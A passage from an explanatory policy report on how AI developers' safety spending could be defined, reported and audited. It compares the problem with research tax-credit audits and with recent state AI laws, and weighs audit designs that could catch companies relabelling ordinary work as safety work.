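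The draft test would give a fourth answer. Suppose records show that $50 million of the post-training was for reducing named risks, $10 million of the monitoring bill was for developing new classifiers, and $8 million of the evaluation bill was for devising new tests. All the alignment and interpretability work qualifies. The total is:

$60 million + $8 million + $50 million + $10 million = $128 million, or 6.4%

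This figure depends on how the developer divided three of its bills, and each division is partly a judgement. The 80% rule adds more uncertainty. If every project that passed was only 80% safety-directed, the $128 million would include $102.4 million of safety-directed work, or 5.1% of the budget.

A developer could also exploit the rule by combining $15 million of capability work with its $60 million of alignment and interpretability work. Exactly 80% of the $75 million project would be for safety, so all of it would count. Counting only the safety-directed part of each project would prevent this, but the developer would need to keep more detailed records.

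Even an accurate share doesn't show where the money came from. If the developer moved $80 million from capability research to safety research, the strict share would double to 8%. If it took the money from serving customers instead, its research budget would grow to $2.08 billion and the share would be 7.7%. The percentages are nearly the same, but in Gan's model only the first choice delays new capabilities. A developer could also raise the share without doing more safety work, by cutting other research. The developer should therefore publish the amounts along with the percentage.

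### Could developers reuse their tax records?

A developer that claims the research credit may already have some of the records it would need for a safety report, especially once Section G requires most claimants to list their largest projects. It could reuse the same project names and time records.

The dollar amounts would need more work, because the credit leaves out some real costs. For an AI developer, the largest may be depreciation on the chips it owns. A developer that uses the directive based on audited accounts may not have divided its spending by project.

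Wages can be misleading in the other direction because they include gains on stock options. Suppose a safety researcher earns a salary of $300,000 and makes $2 million from exercising options granted several years ago. If all her earlier and current work was qualified research, her research wages for this year are $2.3 million. A rising share price could therefore make a developer's safety spending appear to jump even if nobody did more work.

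The main thing missing from the tax records is each project's purpose. A developer can tell the IRS that a project aims to make a model more reliable. That is enough for Section 41, but "more reliable" could mean fewer dangerous answers or fewer mistakes in spreadsheets.

A developer's tax descriptions could still be a useful check. If it told the IRS that a project was meant to make its coding assistant faster, then later reported the project as safety research, a reviewer with both documents would have good reason to question the later report. In *George*, the poultry company's feed recipes were persuasive partly because it had kept them for another purpose. A developer's tax descriptions are less neutral because it wrote them to win a credit, but it had no reason to exaggerate the safety content.

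Compute logs might be better evidence. Dean and Larsen want developers to record who ran each research job, when, on which type of chip, and with what code and data. Developers would publish how they divided their compute overall and describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A reviewer could then compare a project's stated purpose with the data its team used, and notice, for example, if a project supposedly about refusing dangerous requests had trained mainly on programming problems.

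In one of their invented disclosures, non-capabilities research takes 4% of all compute and capabilities research takes 64%, so non-capabilities research is about 6% of the two combined. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if developers tried hard to evade the rules. If that means 6% of all compute, the possible error is larger than all the non-capabilities research in the example. The method could still detect a large cut in a developer's capabilities research, but not a rise in its safety share from 4% to 5%.

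Developers could fill the gap in their tax records by writing a short entry at the start of each project, naming the risk and the intended safeguard. Capability projects would need an entry too, with the risk left blank, so that a reviewer could see which ones were later reclassified. A developer could still write an insincere entry, but it would have to do so before knowing which projects it would need to count as safety spending to reach a promised percentage.

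## What does a tax audit have that a safety attestation would lack?

The developer in the last example could announce that it spends $128 million on safety, or 6.4% of its $2 billion research budget, and hire an outside firm to confirm the figure. The firm would produce an attestation, a signed, independent conclusion on whether a claim meets stated criteria. The firm's staff could read accounts and interview engineers much as an IRS examiner does. But the IRS examiner also has a statute that defines research, legal powers to obtain evidence, and decades of court rulings on difficult cases.

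### Seven advantages and their substitutes

The table lists what an IRS examiner can rely on and what could replace it in a voluntary or legally required safety attestation.

| | Tax audit | Voluntary attestation | Mandated attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Section 41 and its regulations | A published definition that the developer adopts before the year starts | A definition in law or from a standards body |
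| Records | A company without usable records can lose its credit | A contract listing the records to keep, such as project entries and compute logs | A legal duty to keep them for a fixed period |
| Access | A summons that a court can enforce | A contract, with any refusal made public | A legal right of access, with fines for refusal |
| Burden of proof | On the company | The auditor counts only spending that the evidence supports | The same rule, in law |
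| Penalties | Repayment with interest, and sometimes a fine | A public correction, or the auditor's refusal to sign | Fines that rise with the overstatement |
| Appeal | The IRS's appeals office, then the courts | Arbitration | A regulator, then the courts |
| Published rulings | Court opinions | Summaries of difficult classifications | Decisions of an oversight body |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several of these substitutes for use in outside audits of leading developers' safety claims. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, assuming that the missing material would have hurt the company's case. Companies could also correct factual errors in a draft report and take unresolved disputes to arbitration.

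An adverse inference is weaker than a summons. A private auditor has only the rights in its contract, and the developer can hire someone else next year. These contracts are usually confidential, so the public might never learn that an auditor asked for the compute logs and didn't receive them. A law could give examiners more power. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, one federal bill would make developers hand over code, training data and other technical material on request, or risk a fine of at least $1 million a day.

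The burden of proof could change the published figure more than any other item in the table. Suppose the developer has only vague records for the $50 million of post-training it counted as safety work. An auditor following the tax rule would exclude that amount, and the safety share would fall from 6.4% to 3.9%. But many attestations offer only "limited assurance", in which the auditor reports finding no sign that the claim is wrong. The 6.4% could then stand, because vague records do not show that the money went elsewhere.

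Penalties are also harder to reproduce in a safety attestation. When the IRS disallowed $2.1 million of the pump maker's expenses, the company lost $294,000 of credit, and a standard 20% penalty would have added $58,800. A developer that overstates its safety spending by $2.1 million has received no credit, so it has nothing to repay. Any financial penalty would have to come from a contract or a new law.

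Published rulings take the longest to build up. After *Union Carbide*, manufacturers and examiners knew how one court had treated raw materials used in factory experiments. If a private auditor decides that half of a developer's post-training counts as safety work, another auditor may decide differently for a competitor, and neither will know about the other's decision. Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. If such a body also published its decisions on difficult projects, without naming the developers, auditors would gradually acquire something like case law.

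### Who gains from a larger figure?

When a company overstates its research, the government loses tax revenue, so the government has a financial reason to pay examiners. When a developer exaggerates its safety spending, it may win over customers, recruits or regulators, but nobody loses an identifiable sum of money, so nobody has the same financial reason to pay for a check.

A developer's reputation also does not grow steadily with each dollar it spends on safety. Many more people would notice if it promised a 20% safety share and reported 19% than if its share rose from 6.4% to 6.5%. A public promise can therefore create a threshold even without a law, and the developer has most reason to stretch its definition of safety spending when it is just short of that threshold.

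The threshold would matter much more if the law set a minimum for safety spending. In the best-known proposal, from October 2023, a group of leading AI researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethical use (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*, 2023). VentureBeat's *AI godfathers Bengio and Hinton* adds that the researchers wanted this funding to be comparable to funding for AI capabilities.

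The developer with a $2 billion research budget would need to spend $667 million on safety to meet this minimum. Only $128 million of its spending qualifies under the draft safety test, so it is $539 million short. If it could count everything related to safety, the total would be $350 million and it would be $317 million short. The broader definition would save it $222 million without any change in its work. Chinese companies relabelled costs to reach a research threshold, and a developer would have the same kind of incentive.

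A spending minimum would also need a penalty that grew with the shortfall. If the fine were capped at $1 million, a developer $317 million short would find it much cheaper to pay the fine than to make up the difference.

A more basic objection is that spending measures what goes into safety work, not how safe the models are. One developer might spend $600 million on research that finds nothing useful, while another spends $60 million on a monitor that reliably catches dangerous behaviour. A minimum spending share would favour the first. It could also discourage efficiency, because if a developer did the same safety research at half the cost, its share would fall.

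The research credit also rewards spending on failed experiments, but Congress wanted more research from companies and accepted that some of it would not work. The public wants safe models, and examining the models and how developers control them tests safety more directly than a spending figure does. The figure is more useful for checking a promise about resources, or for showing whether safety work is keeping pace with the rest of a developer's research.

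### Do existing AI laws cover spending?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) are similar laws on the largest AI developers. They apply mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations.

| Law | Main duties begin | Independent audit | Maximum fine | Must developers report safety spending? |
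|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, but a state office can add reporting requirements |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2028 | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No |

All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, for example because a model escaped its developer's control. The ban might cover false claims about spending to prevent such an escape, but probably not false claims about spending to prevent fraud or protect children.

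A state would struggle to win such a case. Its attorney general would have to sue and would normally have to prove the claim false. The laws also exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Without an agreed definition of safety spending, a developer could call almost any of the percentages in the last section reasonable. California's legislators added the good-faith exemption while revising the bill and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

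The ban may also encourage silence. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that developers can avoid the risk of a misleading statement by not talking about catastrophic risk at all. Developers could likewise avoid publishing a false safety share by publishing none, so a state that wants the figure has good reason to require it instead of only punishing errors in figures that developers volunteer.

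The laws could still make a spending promise enforceable. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so a developer that included a minimum share of spending on safety could be fined for missing it. From 2028 an Illinois auditor would also have to check that promise, because the audit covers compliance with the framework. However, no developer has to include such a promise, and one that did could later remove it by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

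New York comes closest to being able to require a spending figure without a new law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version of the act, signed in March 2026, gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office can consider further reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". A rule requiring developers to report spending by category could plausibly fit that description, although developers might challenge it.

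### What the Illinois audit adds

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the annual audit as the most significant difference between the Illinois law and those of the other two states. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's fee also cannot depend on the result, whereas research credit consultants' fees often do.

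Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audit covers both the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the results. If Illinois also required developers to report their safety spending, the state would already have a procedure for checking the figure.

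State officials would still see less than an IRS examiner does. The developer sends them a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The developer must keep the full report while it offers the model and for five years afterwards, but officials who doubted the auditor's judgement might not be able to read the auditor's reasoning.

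Congress could replace these arrangements. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would require independent safety audits nationally and, for three years, override state laws on model development. They later introduced the audit and transparency provisions as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

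### Advertising and investor law

Older federal laws, though not written for AI, apply more directly to spending claims. Consumer-protection law bans deceptive advertising, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A developer that advertised that 20% of its spending goes to safety would need evidence, much as a company claiming the research credit does.

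Securities law bans materially false statements to investors. If a company includes a false figure in the document it files to sell shares to the public, investors can generally sue it even if the error was honest. Anthropic's filing in October makes this a practical concern for at least one large developer.

Neither law requires a developer to publish its safety spending, and publishing a false figure violates them only if the figure would matter to customers or investors. Promises are harder to challenge than statements about the past. Someone suing over OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge would probably have to show that the company did not intend to keep the pledge when it made it.

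### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". They designed the levels for claims about safety and security, not budgets, but the access an auditor has at each level gives an idea of how well they could check a spending claim.

| Level | Duration | Relevant access | Rough cost | Likely use for a spending claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Some internal documents and staff interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Finding obvious contradictions |
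| 2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and interviews across several teams | $1 million or more | Comparing the claimed share with internal records |
| 3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounts and authority to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Finding large training runs missing from the total |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Detecting deliberate falsification |

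The costs are the proposal's own estimates and are very uncertain. In January 2026, the proposal described only the first level as immediately achievable. It projected that the second would become possible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it, and the fourth in late 2027 at the earliest.

Even the second level would not be enough to verify a claim in dollars. The proposal's list of information that auditors might need includes compute allocation logs, but not budgets, payroll or time records. An auditor could use those logs to examine Anthropic's claim that safety took about 6% of research compute, but not a similar claim about research spending. At the lower levels, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to take even claims about compute largely on trust.

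### Three workable designs

A developer or regulator would not have to reproduce the whole tax system. The following designs differ in how much the outsider checks.

| Design | Evidence | Expertise | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified definition with self-report | A written definition, spending by category and an executive's signature | Safety researchers to approve the definition, and the developer's own accountants | Nobody outside checks whether projects fit the definition |
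| Sampled project audit | Dated project entries, compute logs, time records and interviews | Machine-learning engineers, with an accountant | A wide margin of error, and projects missing from the list |
| Full annual attestation | All of the above, plus complete accounts, payroll and data-centre records | An accounting firm with machine-learning and computing specialists | High cost, scarce experts and an auditor who wants to keep the client |

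In the first design, an outside body approves the definition before the year begins, and the developer applies it. The German certification office similarly tells companies early whether individual projects qualify. The developer publishes its spending on research, evaluations, post-training and monitoring separately, and an executive certifies that the figures follow the definition. Large companies already sign a similar certification when they base their research credit on audited accounts.

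Developers could start attesting to their safety spending almost at once. Anthropic's published framework for AI transparency rules would have companies certify their own compliance and keep copies of their safety policies for at least five years. Signing an attestation mainly commits the developer to a precise claim, which a regulator or a former employee could later contradict. But the signature cannot show whether a $10 million training project was for safety.

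The sampled audit tests that classification. Suppose the developer's $128 million covers 400 projects costing $320,000 each. The auditor picks 40 at random and finds that 30 pass the draft safety test. The best estimate is that 75% of the money qualifies, or $96 million. With only 40 projects sampled, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the correct figure could plausibly be between $79 million and $113 million, or 3.9% to 5.7% of the research budget.

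The auditor could be fairly confident that the published 6.4% was too high. Halving the margin of error would require sampling about four times as many projects. The auditor should also sample the projects that the developer did not count as safety work, since a developer addressing investors might have reason to leave some safety projects out.

A full attestation would also check the total budget. If the developer left $400 million of training runs out of its research budget, the same $128 million of safety spending would appear to be 8% of the total instead of 6.4%, and an auditor who looked only at safety projects would miss the omission. To find the missing runs, the auditor would have to compare the accounts with records of how the developer's chips were used. A full attestation is the only one of the three designs that could support a legal minimum, because a developer just short of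 the threshold could pass by understating the total as easily as by overstating its safety spending.

### The case against copying tax audits

The poultry company in *George* did its research between 2012 and 2014 and got its ruling in 2026. An AI developer might replace its models many times in twelve years, so a ruling on its old safety budget would be of little use. Tax disputes are also expensive, and each side has an incentive to share only what helps its case.

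Much of this delay comes from examining work years afterwards and then arguing over money. An auditor who sampled projects every few months could interview staff while they still remembered the work, and arbitration could settle disagreements faster than a court. But the decisions would be less reliable, since an arbitrator working quickly would lack the sworn testimony and cross-examination that exposed gaps in some tax claims.

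A $1 million audit would be a small expense for a large developer, at 0.05% of a $2 billion research budget. The shortage of experts is a harder objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues note that few people have the necessary technical knowledge and that many of them own shares in AI companies. An engineer who spends a month classifying another company's projects also cannot spend that month testing whether its models are dangerous. This shortage is a reason to check a small sample of projects rather than audit every one.

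Developers also worry about what auditors might reveal. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that the federal draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets and private records at risk. To address this concern, Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking and require auditors to work on the developers' premises. Those precautions are reasonable, but they make it harder for anyone to review the auditor's work later.

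What people say would still need checking in a friendlier process than a tax audit. Like the employees in *George*, safety researchers could be sincere about a project and still be wrong about how much of its compute went to improving the product.

The most serious objection to rewarding a developer for its reported safety share is relabelling. Once the share affects the developer's legal position, managers have a reason to describe ordinary work as safety work, and auditors may end up arguing about descriptions. The developer might also choose projects because they are easy to classify, and neglect useful safety work that also improves its product.

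Leaving the figure unchecked does not solve this problem, because a developer can already relabel its work as safety work to improve its reputation, with little risk of being caught. A regulator could reduce the temptation by requiring developers to publish spending in each category separately and by setting no minimum share for safety. It could also check random samples of projects to measure how often developers misclassify them before deciding whether to reward or penalize developers based on the total.

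Someone would still have to enforce the rules. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen, who said that without federal workers to pursue violations, the federal draft is "just words on paper". New York and Illinois partly address this by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. A legislature could fund auditors the same way, so that the auditors would not depend on the developer for their next contract.
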